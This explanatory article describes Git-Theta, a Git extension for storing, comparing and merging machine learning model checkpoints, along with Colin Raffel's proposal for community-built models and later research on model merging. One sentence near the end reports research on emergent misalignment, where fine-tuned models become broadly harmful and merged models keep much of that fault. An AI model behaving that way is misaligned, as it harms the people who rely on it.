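# Colin Raffel and Git-Theta: version control for machine learning models

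## What problem was Git-Theta built to solve?

Git-Theta is an extension to Git, the program that most software developers use to record and combine changes to their code. It lets a team see which parts of a machine learning model changed between two versions, go back to an earlier version, and merge versions that different people trained separately. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester and colleagues introduced it in *Git-Theta*, a paper for the July 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning. Colin Raffel, the last of the paper's nine authors, had been asking for such tools since 2021.

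Raffel is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto and the first author of the 2020 paper behind T5, a language model from which many later ones descend. His lab looks for ways for scattered groups to develop models together. According to CIFAR's *De-risking and de-mystifying large-scale AI* (2026), this work is motivated by concern about the power that AI gives to a few companies with large resources.

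### Models, and how programmers share work

A neural network consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that combines them with an input to compute an output. Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are good enough. Developers save the parameters to a file, called a checkpoint, at the end of training and usually at intervals along the way. Anyone who has a checkpoint and the code has the model.

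Few people train a machine learning model from scratch. Most take a pre-trained model, which someone else has trained on a large body of data, and train it a little further on examples of their own task, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable. This is called fine-tuning. It takes much less data and computing than pre-training, so one pre-trained model can have many variants. When Kandpal and colleagues wrote their paper, the Hugging Face Hub, the main public site for sharing models, held more than 10,000 variants of a single language model, BERT.

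Programmers have long had good tools for collaborating. A project in Git is a chain of commits, each a snapshot of the project's files with a link to the snapshot before it, so anyone can look up what changed and undo it. To try something, a contributor opens a branch, a separate line of commits, and later merges it into the main one. If two people have changed the same lines in incompatible ways, Git reports a merge conflict and leaves them to resolve it.

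In open-source projects, where the code is public and most contributors are strangers, a small group of maintainers controls changes to the main branch. An outsider sends them a pull request, a proposal to merge her commits. Automated tests check that the program still does what it did before, and the maintainers accept or reject the request. People who cannot agree with the maintainers can fork the project, which means copying all of it and developing it their own way.

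### Raffel's proposal

Nothing like this existed for models. On 8 December 2021 Raffel published an essay, *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*. He complained that pre-training had become so expensive that small teams inside rich corporations made most of the popular models, and everyone else had no part in designing them. One estimate put the cost of training OpenAI's GPT-3 at $4.6 million. He also complained that makers left a released model unchanged until a better one replaced it, even when people knew of faults they would have liked to correct.

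Raffel used the programming language Python as a contrast. If Python had stayed frozen at its first release, it would have no sets, Boolean variables or Unicode support. It would also lack thousands of bug fixes, most of them from the wider community of Python developers. Users could adopt most of these improvements without changing their own programs.

Raffel's complaint about rich corporations was fair when he made it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the Hugging Face Hub's download records and found that Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40 to 60% of downloads before late 2022. Their share has since dropped sharply as unaffiliated developers and then Chinese companies gained share, so this part of his argument is weaker now.

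*Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found that 71% of the models on the site had fewer than five commits, and that the median model had one author. The file people edited most often was a file of parameters. This probably doesn't contradict Raffel's point about frozen models, because the median gap between commits was 27 minutes, which looks more like somebody finishing an upload than years of upkeep.

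Raffel thought a community would need five things before it could maintain a model the way Python's developers maintain Python: updates small enough to share, a way to merge them, a way to vet them, version numbers that show users what will still work, and models made of separable parts.

Small updates are the hardest to reconcile with how training works. Gradient descent, the standard method, calculates which direction to move each parameter to reduce the error, then moves them all at once. Even a short training run therefore changes every number in the checkpoint, whereas a programmer's patch might change three lines out of thousands. Raffel's answer drew on work he had just done with two students. In *Training Neural Networks with Fixed Sparse Masks*, Sung, Nair and Raffel (2021) scored each parameter by its Fisher information, an estimate of how much changing it would alter the model's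 output, and then trained only those with the highest scores.

Training only a small share of a model's parameters worked well for fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Sung and colleagues' BERT model with 330 million parameters averaged 82.6 when they trained 0.5% of the parameters and 82.5 when they trained all of them. Picking the 0.5% at random gave 76.8. A file of these changes holds only the new values and their positions, so it is about a hundredth the size of the full checkpoint. The method worked less well for training from scratch. An image classifier that reached 93.9% accuracy with ordinary training reached 78.5% when the same 0.5% of its parameters were trained throughout. Letting the selection change after each pass through the data raised accuracy to 90.5%, but then each pass adds its own set of changes to the record. Raffel also pointed to adapters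 as a way to keep updates small. These are tiny new subnetworks that a developer inserts into a model and trains without changing the rest of it.

For merging, the simplest method is to average the parameters of two models, number by number. Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, weighted the average by Fisher information, so that each merged value lies closest to that of the model whose output depends on it most. For two models with values θ₁ and θ₂ for some parameter, and Fisher information F₁ and F₂, the merged value (if both models count equally) is

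(F₁θ₁ + F₂θ₂) / (F₁ + F₂).

If the values are 1 and 2 and their Fisher scores are 9 and 1, a plain average gives 1.5 and the weighted average gives 1.1. In an experiment close to the community setting Raffel had in mind, they downloaded five BERT checkpoints for each of three tasks from Hugging Face, all fine-tuned by other people who had chosen their own settings, and merged each set of five. The weighted average beat the plain one on all three tasks. It also did about as well as averaging the predictions of all five models, with a fifth of the computation.

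But Matena and Raffel limited the method to models with the same architecture and the same starting parameters, which in practice means descendants of one pre-trained model. The method also requires Fisher scores computed from examples of each model's training data, so a maintainer needs more than a checkpoint to use it.

The comparison with software is loosest when it comes to vetting contributions. A test of a program usually passes or fails. Raffel noted that the usual way to judge a pre-trained model is to fine-tune it on dozens of tasks and measure the results, and each task takes hundreds or thousands of training steps. Doing that for every pull request could take more computation than the contribution is worth. He suggested reusing the updates from earlier fine-tuning runs, or building models that perform many tasks without fine-tuning, which could be tested without any training. In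 the revised essay, he added a more basic difficulty, taken from the software engineering researcher Christian Kästner, that a model can be judged acceptable or unacceptable for some use, but it may not mean anything to call it "correct".

Raffel borrowed his version numbers almost unchanged from semantic versioning, a convention that many software projects follow. In that convention, a step from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 means only bug fixes, a step to 1.1.0 adds features without breaking anything, and a step to 2.0.0 may break programs that relied on the old version. Raffel proposed that the smallest step for a model would change some parameters with no significant loss on the tasks the model supports. The middle step could alter the architecture but keep most of the parameters, and the largest could replace the model entirely.

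Hugging Face had still not adopted any such system three years later. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) examined 52,227 language models there and counted 148 naming practices. Neither the version names nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to parameter files. The kinds of change in major and minor versions did not differ significantly.

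Modularity, the last item, would let a developer add a part to a model much as a programmer adds a library to a program. In Raffel's example, one group might add a module for a new language to a core model for understanding language, and another group might add a module that looks things up in Wikipedia. Each module would come with a list of the core model versions it works with.

He ended the essay with an invented history of a language model called CLAMP. A university with little computing power trains a passable first version and releases it as 1.0.0, along with a set of tests. Two other organisations train it further at the same time, without knowing of each other, and the maintainers merge both updates into 1.0.1. Researchers notice that language models do poorly on English written by non-native speakers, and their test for this is added to the set. An institute offers a technique for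 shrinking the model, but the compressed CLAMP does worse on the new test, so the maintainers reject the change. Students add more languages (version 1.1.0), and a group that wants a model for source code forks the project. Some years later, a charity pays to retrain the model from scratch on a better architecture, and this becomes 2.0.0.

The rejected compression is the most telling episode because no one in it makes a mistake. A smaller model is an improvement for many users, and without a shared test it would have been accepted without anyone noticing the harm to others. The story also extrapolates a good deal from the research of 2021. CLAMP's first outside contributors continue its general training while changing only a few parameters, but the experiments of Sung and colleagues had covered fine-tuning and small image classifiers, not the further pre-training of a language model.

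*Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computing, printed a revised and shorter version in February 2023 as *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software*. Raffel replaced CLAMP with two real community efforts, SahajBERT and BLOOM, which he cited as proof that people wanted to build models together. He wrote that there was "no mature tooling" to support them.

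### The tools of 2023

Developers could already keep old versions of a model, but plain Git was poorly suited to this because it stores a fresh copy of any file that changes. These copies take little space for a page of code but a great deal for a checkpoint of several gigabytes. Many developers therefore used Git Large File Storage, or Git LFS. When a developer adds a large file to a project, Git LFS puts the contents in a separate store and gives Git a short pointer file instead. This text file records the size of the original and its hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents. When somebody later checks out that version, Git LFS uses the pointer to fetch the contents from the store or a local copy and restores the original file.

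That keeps Git's own history small, but Git LFS doesn't track what is inside the file, so it stores another complete copy even if only one parameter changes. The BERT model that Sung and colleagues trained takes up about 1 GB, so a hundred commits would fill about 100 GB even if each changed a single number. Training only 0.5% of the parameters would therefore save no storage. Git LFS also couldn't merge two branches that had each changed the checkpoint, so the user had to resolve the conflict. When a user requested the difference between two versions, it reported only that they were not identical.

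Kandpal and colleagues found that DVC, MLflow, Weights & Biases and Neptune, which track data, experiments or models, all treated a checkpoint as one opaque block. So did the Hugging Face Hub, which has since changed its storage system. AdapterHub and ModelHub came closer, but neither supported merging. AdapterHub let people share small add-ons to a pre-trained model but kept no running history of the model, while ModelHub, from 2017, tried to save space when storing multiple versions. Many researchers kept the code and training settings in Git but not the parameters, so they could recover an old version only by training it again.

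The authors therefore hypothesized that the missing functions were "a major reason" why people almost never build models collaboratively. They asked what might happen if someone could track, combine and reuse the work behind those 10,000 BERT variants.

Their paper does not test the hypothesis, and the BERT variants do not settle it, because their creators may have wanted models for their own tasks and had no wish to contribute anything back. BLOOM is also some evidence against the strong form of the claim, because 22 people had contributed to its Hugging Face repository by 2023 using ordinary tools. Better tools would clearly have made such work easier. It is harder to say whether they would have made it common, since Raffel's essay gives the cost of pre-training as another reason so few people take part.

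Version control was only part of what the authors thought was needed. The UNC-Chapel Hill Department of Computer Science (2022) announced that Raffel had won a five-year grant of more than $535,700 from the US National Science Foundation for the wider programme. *Building Machine Learning Models like Open-Source Software with git-theta*, a 2023 talk by Kandpal and Raffel, listed five needs, slightly different from those in the essay. It kept small updates, merging and modular parts, no longer listed vetting separately, and added a way for people without large computers to train and run large models. For this they pointed to Petals, a system that spreads a model's layers over many volunteers' machines, connected through the internet. Version control came last, and it depended on the research into small updates and merging. A tool that stores only what has changed saves little if training changes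 everything, and a merge command needs some method of merging.

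## How does Git-Theta store, compare and merge a model?

A checkpoint holds a model's parameters in named arrays, such as a layer's weight matrix or its bias vector (the numbers the layer adds to its output). Kandpal and colleagues call each array a parameter group. Git-Theta checks, stores and merges each group separately, much as Git handles the files in a folder.

Git-Theta works with unmodified Git, because Git lets outside programs handle certain steps for certain files. After installing Git-Theta, a user with a checkpoint named `model.pt` runs `git theta track model.pt`. This adds one line to a settings file, and Git then runs Git-Theta's programs whenever it stores, compares or merges that checkpoint. For everything else, the user runs ordinary Git commands.

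### From checkpoint to commit and back

When the user runs `git add model.pt`, Git passes the checkpoint through Git-Theta's clean filter, a program that converts a file on its way into Git. A smudge filter converts it back on the way out. The clean filter splits the checkpoint into parameter groups and compares each one with its previous version. If a group has changed, the filter reduces the change to as few numbers as it can and stores them with Git LFS. Otherwise, it records a reference to the copy already in storage.

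The filter then writes a metadata text file that lists each group's shape, number format, hash, update type and Git LFS pointer. Git tracks only this text file. On `git commit`, Git-Theta records which stored objects are new in that commit, and on `git push` it uploads them to a Git LFS server.

Another contributor who fetches the commit receives only the metadata file at first. When she checks the commit out, the smudge filter reads the metadata, collects the stored values from her own disk or the server, and writes a checkpoint in the original format, which her training code can load as usual. Git-Theta stores a parameter group only once if it is the same on several branches.

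Anyone who clones the model's repository needs Git-Theta installed to get the model. *extending git functionality* (2025), a guide to Git's extension points, explains that a filter cannot install itself, so people who clone a Git LFS project without Git LFS get only the pointer files. Someone without Git-Theta would likewise get metadata instead of the model.

### Four kinds of update

The space a change takes up depends on how the contributor trained the model. Git-Theta has four built-in ways to describe a change to a parameter group. One such group, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, would have 16,777,216 values.

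| Type of update | What Git-Theta stores | Numbers stored for this matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | Every new value | 16,777,216 |
| Sparse, with 0.5% of values changed | The changes and their positions | About 168,000 |
| Low-rank, with rank 8 | Two thin matrices | 65,536 |
| (IA)³ | One scaling factor per row | 4,096 |

A dense update replaces the whole matrix and saves no space. Sparse updates suit methods like that of Sung and colleagues, which train only a small, selected set of parameters. The figure in the table counts one position for each changed value.

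Low-rank updates come from LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method that leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices beside it. With rank 8, the first (R) has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and the second (C) has 8 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product RC is a full-size matrix, so the model can use

W + RC

as its new weights. The two thin matrices have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 values between them, 256 times fewer than W. The saving comes with a restriction, since most possible changes to W are not the product of two matrices this thin. LoRA searches only among those that are.

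Kandpal and Raffel describe (IA)³ as rescaling activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes from its input. If each row of a layer's weight matrix produces one output, making the fifth output 20% larger has the same effect as multiplying the fifth row by 1.2. One factor per row therefore describes the whole change.

Except for dense updates, all of these need an earlier version of the matrix to build on. Suppose the first commit stores W in full, the second adds a low-rank update and the third adds a sparse update S. To check out the third commit, Git-Theta finds S and a reference to the commit that holds the previous value. There it finds R and C and another reference, which leads to W. A dense update depends on nothing earlier, so the search stops, and Git-Theta computes

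W + RC + S.

At checkout, the smudge filter rebuilds each parameter group separately by collecting its updates and adding them up. If a fourth commit replaces a matrix with a dense update, later versions of that matrix need nothing from the first three commits. A long run of small updates saves storage, but the filter then has more updates to combine at each checkout.

### Why the thin matrices need a file of their own

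After training with LoRA, many people add RC to W and save the result as a normal checkpoint. This is the most convenient way to save the model, because anyone can then use it without special code. But it changes every value in the matrix, so Git-Theta stores a dense update and the contributor loses LoRA's entire storage saving.

Git-Theta's update code can infer changes by subtracting the old matrix from the new one. For a sparse update, it keeps the nonzero differences. Subtraction would recover RC only approximately, because computers store these numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. Once the training program has rounded W + RC, subtracting W gives RC plus a small error in nearly every position. In general, no pair of matrices with rank 8 reproduces that result exactly.

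Kandpal and colleagues therefore let the contributor supply R and C directly. She saves them in a second file, `updates.pt`, and runs

`git theta add model.pt --update-type low-rank --update-path updates.pt`

Git-Theta matches groups in the two files by name. For a group named `/layer1/weights`, it looks in the second file for `/layer1/weights/R` and `/layer1/weights/C`. It stores those and applies them at checkout, so the next person still gets a complete model. This also ties the update to the exact weights it was trained with. A contributor who kept the two files separately could change one and forget the other, and the model might then perform badly.

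The README (the project's user guide) also describes a simpler way to keep most of the saving, in which Git-Theta stores R and C as extra parameter groups inside the checkpoint. The model's own code then has to apply them, and the checkpoint accumulates old updates over many rounds of fine-tuning.

### How Git-Theta decides that a group has changed

To save space, Git-Theta must recognize which groups have not changed. It first compares the shape and number format in the metadata, and if either differs, the group has changed. If both match, it compares hashes of the values, which avoids loading both versions of a large matrix into memory.

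An ordinary hash is too sensitive for this because it changes completely if one bit of the input changes, and rounding can easily change a bit. On most computers, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two machines that add numbers in a different order can therefore rebuild the same matrix with tiny differences. With an ordinary hash, Git-Theta would treat the matrix as changed and store it again, even though nobody had trained it.

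Kandpal and colleagues use a locality-sensitive hash, which is designed to give the same result for inputs that are very close together. They chose a method that Datar and colleagues published in 2004. It treats the values in a group as one long list x, projects that list onto a random line and records which segment of the line it lands in. In symbols,

h(x) = ⌊(a · x + b) / w⌋.

Here, a is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and it has the same length as x. To compute a · x, multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The segments have width w, b is a random offset between 0 and w, and the brackets mean rounding down to a whole number.

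Suppose w is 1, b is 0.3 and a · x comes to 4.25. The sum is 4.55, so the hash is 4. If rounding noise moves the projection to 4.2500001, the hash is still 4, but a real change that moves it to 6.1 gives a hash of 6. The method works because the projections of two lists differ by a random amount, typically about the size of the Euclidean distance between the lists (the square root of the sum of the squared differences).

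Two very different matrices can land in the same segment of a single line, so Git-Theta uses 16 hash functions, each with its own line. It reuses a fixed pool of random numbers so that it can hash parameter groups of any size.

The result is still a matter of probability. A value that lies just below the edge of a segment can cross it after a tiny nudge. The general guarantee has two parts:

- If the distance between x and y is at most d₁, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≥ p₁.
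- If the distance between x and y is at least d₂, then Pr[h(x) = h(y)] ≤ p₂.

The paper has p₁ in both lines, but the second should be p₂. Lecture notes from LUMS, a university in Lahore, explain that p₁ should be close to 1, so that near-identical items rarely get different hashes, and p₂ close to 0, so that different items rarely get the same hash. In Git-Theta, the first mistake wastes some storage, and the second is worse because it discards a contributor's change.

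The developers set the hash so that two versions less than 10⁻⁸ apart match with at least 99% probability. If they are between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁶ apart, Git-Theta compares the values directly with a standard function that accepts small differences.

These limits are stricter than they look for a large matrix, because the distance adds up over all its values. A parameter of about 0.02 in the common 32-bit format has a rounding step of about 1.9 × 10⁻⁹. If every value in the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix were off by one step, the distance would be 4,096 times as large, about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. That exceeds both limits, so Git-Theta would probably store a new copy. The hash therefore protects against noise in a small share of a large matrix's values, but not in all of them.

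A match also doesn't prove that the model behaves the same. Kandpal and colleagues point out that a change too small to alter the hash could still change a prediction. Ruling this out could mean testing the model on every input it might receive, which is not feasible.

### What a diff shows

`git diff` lists the parameter groups added, modified or removed between two versions, which is more useful to a maintainer than learning only that two files differ. For example, the maintainer can check a contributor's claim to have trained only the last layer.

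Git-Theta's list of changed parameter groups is much less informative than a diff of source code. A programmer who reads three changed lines of code can often work out what the program will do differently, but no one can tell from the name of a changed matrix which of the model's answers have changed or whether they are better. After ordinary fine-tuning, the list may include nearly every group in the model. A maintainer still has to run the model on tests, which Git-Theta does not do.

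### Merging two branches

If two contributors start from the same commit and train the model on separate branches, the maintainer can combine their work with `git merge`. Git-Theta loads the metadata for both branches and for that commit, their common ancestor. It skips any group that is the same on both branches. For a conflict, it shows a menu with options to keep the current branch's version, take the other branch's version or average the two. The paper also lists going back to the ancestor's version, which discards both changes.

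Averaging is the only one of these that combines the two contributors' work, and it doesn't combine them as a text merge does. Suppose a parameter was 1.00 in the common ancestor. One contributor's training raised it by 0.40 to 1.40, and the other's lowered it by 0.20 to 0.80. The average is

(1.40 + 0.80) / 2 = 1.10 = 1.00 + 0.40/2 − 0.20/2.

Averaging the two models halves each contributor's change. When two programmers edit different lines of a file, Git applies both edits in full, and the equivalent here would be 1.00 + 0.40 − 0.20 = 1.20. The changes shrink further with more models, since averaging K models gives each model's change a weight of 1/K, according to Oxford Mathematics' account of a more general merging method.

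The case where only one branch has changed a group matters more for the collaboration Raffel wanted, in which contributors train small parts of a model. The paper describes the menu as a way to resolve conflicts in groups that both branches modified. According to Git-Theta's README, however, the merge tool prompts the user about each parameter that differs between the two models, which would include groups that only one contributor had trained. If the maintainer then chose to average, a value that the contributor had changed from 1.00 to 1.40 would become 1.20, losing half the change even though the other branch had left that value alone. The maintainer could avoid this by taking the changed version, but she would need to know which branch it was on.

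*Model Merging*, a December 2025 tutorial by Raffel, Ehghaghi and Ciccone, presents averaging as the core method of the field and explains when it can be expected to work. If two networks are trained separately from the start, weighted averages of their parameters usually perform badly, partly because the same function can be laid out in many different ways inside a network. If two copies are trained separately only after enough shared training, weighted averages of their parameters tend to perform well. Git branches with a common ancestor normally start from the same parameters, which helps averaging work.

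Halving the changes can be reasonable, because full changes can interfere when two tasks may pull the same parameter in opposite directions. The tutorial compares averaging with task vectors, a method that subtracts the starting parameters from each fine-tuned model's parameters, multiplies the differences by a factor and adds them back to the starting parameters. For two models, a factor of 1/2 gives the plain average and a factor of 1 keeps both changes in full. The best factor has to be found by testing. The tutorial also shows that merged models do worse as the number of tasks grows, and presents several newer methods that reduce this decline.

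*A paradigm of Git for models, and interpretable model diffs*, a blog post that anticipated some of Raffel's proposal, also says that deciding what a merged model should do is harder than finding the parameters that two updates both change. Finding those parameters is fairly easy if each update comes with a list of the ones it changes.

Git-Theta leaves that decision to the maintainer. If she wants a method that Git-Theta's menu doesn't include, such as Matena and Raffel's Fisher-weighted average, she can switch on manual merging. Git-Theta then writes out three complete models, one for each branch and one for the ancestor. She combines them with her own program and saves the result where Git-Theta can find it. The merge then goes into the history as usual.

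### Plug-ins and limits

Developers can also add a merging method to the menu permanently by writing a plug-in, a small Python package that Git-Theta finds when it runs. Each merge plug-in specifies which kinds of conflict it can resolve, so the menu offers only the relevant ones. Other plug-ins can add new types of update or checkpoint formats. PyTorch, TensorFlow and Flax, three common neural network libraries, work without an added plug-in. Using plug-ins was a sensible choice because researchers invent new fine-tuning methods every few months, though somebody has to write and maintain the plug-ins.

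The README advises caution and lists two Git operations that don't fully work. One is rebasing, in which Git replays a branch's commits one by one on top of another branch. Programmers use this to tidy a history before sharing it. Git-Theta doesn't support rebasing for sparse, low-rank or other special updates, probably because these updates refer to specific earlier commits and rebasing replaces commits with new ones. Even with dense updates, a rebase can raise the same conflict repeatedly, which is tedious with a large model.

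An octopus merge combines more than two branches at once, but the developers have tested Git-Theta only on two branches with a shared ancestor. A maintainer can merge three contributions one after another, but if she averages each time, the order affects the result. Suppose all three contributors started from the same version and changed the same parameter group. Her main branch takes the first change in full. Averaging in the second gives each change a weight of one half, and averaging in the third gives the first two one quarter each and the third one half. A single average of all three would give each one third.

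## How well did Git-Theta work when it was tested?

Kandpal and colleagues tested Git-Theta on one language model, T0 3B, which descends from T5 and has about three billion parameters. They took it through a short project of their own design and saved every version with both Git-Theta and Git LFS. They compared Git-Theta only with Git LFS because most other tools for tracking models store versions in much the same way as Git LFS.

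The project had six commits. The first stored the original model, and the second stored it after LoRA training on a dataset called CB. For the next two, the researchers fine-tuned all the parameters, using a dataset called RTE on a new branch and one called ANLI on the main branch. The fifth commit merged the two branches by averaging their parameters. The last removed the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent words and symbols inside the model) of some special markers that T5 models need only in pre-training.

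All three datasets test much the same skill, which is judging whether one statement follows from another. RTE (Recognising Textual Entailment) tests this directly. For example, "Ana sold Tom her bicycle" implies that Tom bought a bicycle. CB (the CommitmentBank) has passages with a claim inside a longer sentence, such as "I doubt that the shop is open", and the model must judge whether the speaker is committed to the claim. ANLI contains examples that people wrote to fool a language model. The researchers used only a small number of training examples from each dataset.

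### Storage and speed

| Commit | Size, Git LFS | Size, Git-Theta | Time to add, Git LFS | Time to add, Git-Theta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original T0 3B | 11.4 GB | 9.6 GB | 2 min 25 s | 14 min 24 s |
| LoRA training on CB | 11.4 GB | 0.27 GB | 2 min 22 s | 7 min 47 s |
| Full fine-tuning on RTE | 11.4 GB | 10.62 GB | 2 min 24 s | 13 min 21 s |
| Full fine-tuning on ANLI | 11.4 GB | 10.4 GB | 2 min 23 s | 10 min 35 s |
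| Merge by averaging | 11.4 GB | 10.6 GB | 2 min 23 s | 15 min 51 s |
| Removal of unused embeddings | 11.4 GB | About 0.001 GB or less | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 41 s |
| Sum of the rows | 68.4 GB | 41.5 GB | 14 min 20 s | 65 min 40 s |

The paper gives Git LFS's total as 57.0 GB, but it should be 68.4 GB. The reported figure is exactly five times 11.4 GB, so the sum probably leaves out a row. Git-Theta used 27% less space than the reported total and 39% less than the corrected one. The paper also gives the size of the last commit as 1,024 kB in the text but 10⁻⁵ GB, or 10 kB, in the table, though this makes no practical difference to the total. The copy with the conference proceedings' footer has both discrepancies.

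Of the 26.9 GB that Git-Theta saved, 22.5 GB came from two commits, the LoRA training and the removal of embeddings. The rest came from compression by TensorStore, the library Git-Theta uses to store parameters. Compression made the two full fine-tunes and the merge 7 to 9% smaller, although nearly every value had changed. Another tool could get the same benefit by compressing its files.

Compression helped most with the original model, which shrank by 16%. Kandpal and colleagues explain that T0 3B's developers trained it with 16-bit numbers but released it in a 32-bit format. This conversion fills the extra 16 bits of each number with zeros, which take up almost no space after compression. But if every parameter had been converted this way, the file should have shrunk by about half. Either many parameters had more than 16 bits of precision, or compression left much of the redundancy in place.

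Git-Theta took 1.5 to 6.7 times as long as Git LFS to add a version, because Git LFS only hashes and copies the file, whereas Git-Theta processes every parameter group. The last commit took almost four minutes with almost nothing to write, so Git-Theta probably spent most of that time reading and checking. Checkouts took 1.1 to 3.2 times as long as with Git LFS.

The benchmark leaves out upload and download times, which Raffel and his co-authors expected to follow file size closely. If they do, Git-Theta would finish the LoRA commit sooner on any connection slower than about 270 megabits per second, because it took about five and a half minutes longer to run but left 11.1 GB less to upload. For the RTE fine-tune, it took 11 minutes longer and saved 0.8 GB, so it would finish sooner only below about 10 megabits per second.

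Kandpal and colleagues expected real projects to use more small updates than their benchmark did. If both full fine-tunes had been LoRA commits of 0.27 GB, Git-Theta's total would have been about 21 GB. The merge would account for half of that, assuming it still stored every value.

### What happened to the model

The researchers also measured the model's performance along the way. Training on CB made it slightly worse at RTE. Merging the ANLI-trained and RTE-trained models then improved RTE performance, as they expected from earlier research on reusing fine-tuned models. They discuss the merge's effect only on RTE, and they describe no comparison that would show whether ANLI helped or whether averaging in some other fine-tuned copy would have worked as well.

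The merge was an easy case for averaging because the two branches started from the same commit, each had been trained on only a few examples, and their tasks were closely related.

The test also involved no independent contributors, and the researchers did not study users. In their slides, Kandpal and Raffel fit the whole history into 14 commands and one choice from the merge menu. Strangers working on a shared model might forget to save their LoRA matrices separately or disagree about which merge to accept, and a scripted test can't measure how often that would happen. The researchers ran everything on one server with 48 processor cores and 256 GB of memory, so someone with a laptop might wait much longer.

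### When does merging preserve what contributors trained?

A merge command is useful to a community only if the merged model keeps most of what each contributor's version learned. Later research shows that whether it does depends heavily on the task.

Averaging checkpoints from a single training run is much safer than merging models from different contributors. Such checkpoints lie along one training path, and averaging them tends to improve a model, according to *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2025). Contributors would instead be merging copies that they had fine-tuned separately, often for different purposes. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), says that a shared starting point and similar training settings help merging succeed, but independent contributors choose their own settings.

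In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a separate copy of each base model for each of eight language tasks, including RTE, and then merged the eight copies. With T5-XL, from the same family as T0 3B, plain averaging reduced accuracy by 20% relative to the fine-tuned copies, averaged over the tasks.

The losses varied widely between tasks. With another model, Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on RTE fell only from 89.9% to 88.1%. On QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it fell from 88.0% to 63.2%. On WNLI, a yes-or-no test of what pronouns refer to, it fell from 78.9% to 19.7%, far worse than guessing. The differences between the five merging methods tested, some more elaborate than others, were not statistically significant (p = 0.575), but the differences between tasks were (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶).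 Judging by the Qwen results, RTE was one of the safest tasks Kandpal and colleagues could have picked.

Merging two models is easier than merging eight, but some pairs still failed when Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their Qwen2.5-3B copies. They tried to predict the failures with four measures based on the parameters, such as how often two contributors' updates moved a parameter in opposite directions. None of the four correlated significantly with the loss, although 28 pairs may be too few to detect a weak relationship. For four of the five merging methods, the loss did correlate with the distance between the two models' hidden states, the numbers that each computes in its last layer, on the same inputs. Git-Theta's diff and merge tools use only the parameters, so a maintainer might learn more by running both models on a few dozen examples before she merges them.

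Part of the explanation is simple geometry. If two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, no merged model can be closer than Δ/2 to both, so its squared distance from at least one of them must be

Δ²/4 or more.

This holds for every merging method, but it only limits how closely a merged model can reproduce both sets of hidden states. A model can sometimes reach the right answer with different hidden states.

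*Will it Merge?* (Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) found that an update survives merging better if the base model already had some ability at the task. The researchers trained 639 LoRA updates, each correcting one factual error in a language model, and merged each with random sets of the others. Corrections survived most often when the right answer was already close to the model's top answer. The pattern was similar for 81 updates that each taught a model a whole task. The most robust updates also survived about equally well regardless of which others they were merged with.

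This seems to conflict with Cao and colleagues' conclusion that failure comes from incompatible tasks. But the two accounts may overlap, because WNLI, the task that failed worst in their tests, had hidden states far from those of nearly every other task.

If Rahamim and colleagues are right, merging is least reliable for the contributions a community would want most, those that teach a model skills it is bad at. They preserved more of these skills by using a weighted average that accounts for the base model's performance, with little or no loss in other skills. Somebody could add this method to Git-Theta as a merge plug-in.

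Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*, tested merging after much heavier training. They trained five experts from each base model, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use (calling external programs), on about 180,000 to 334,000 examples each. Merging the experts by plain averaging kept an average of 66% of their scores with Qwen3-4B and 78% with the larger Qwen3-8B. With the smaller model, science scores hardly changed, but the tool-use score fell from 66.0 to 33.8. The other experts scored just under 30 on tool use, so averaging lost nearly everything the tool-use expert had learned.

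Task arithmetic, the task-vector method described earlier, kept 91% and 96% of the two models' expert scores on average but did even worse on tool use. The average can therefore be high even when one contributor's work is almost entirely lost. Results were much weaker with a Llama model, where the best of six methods kept only 57%. Training a new model to imitate all five experts gave the most balanced results on the Qwen models, but it took 10 to 13 hours, while task arithmetic took under a minute on the smaller Qwen model.

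Merging contributions as they arrive may add to the losses. When Cai and colleagues averaged the five experts into the smaller Qwen model one after another, the result kept 58% of the experts' scores, compared with 66% when they averaged all five at once. They tried only one order. Git-Theta's users would also have to merge branches one after another, or combine the models outside the tool.

Merging doesn't reliably remove faults either. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied behaviours that appear after fine-tuning although nobody trained for them. One was emergent misalignment, in which a model becomes broadly harmful. If both parent models had this fault, the merged model kept most of it. If only one parent had an emergent behaviour, merging usually weakened that behaviour faster than the ability that training was meant to produce. This would help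 reduce unwanted side effects but would also weaken useful ones.

The test closest to Raffel's proposal used models that other people had already published. Hitit and colleagues took 12 public fine-tuned versions of each of four language models, merged random selections of them, and tested the merged models on 16 general benchmarks. Of the six merging methods tested, only task arithmetic reliably beat both the base model and the best individual version, and its gain was generally below 1%. Because the benchmarks tested general ability, the merged models may have kept some of the fine-tuned versions' more specialised skills without this affecting the scores.

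## Who has used Git-Theta, and what do other tools now do?

Kandpal and colleagues released Git-Theta "in hopes of kickstarting a new era of collaborative model development". There is little sign that anyone outside the project has developed a model with it. In May 2024, about a year after the paper appeared, the package had 194 stars on GitHub (users star a project to bookmark it or show approval), 9 forks and 131 downloads in a month.

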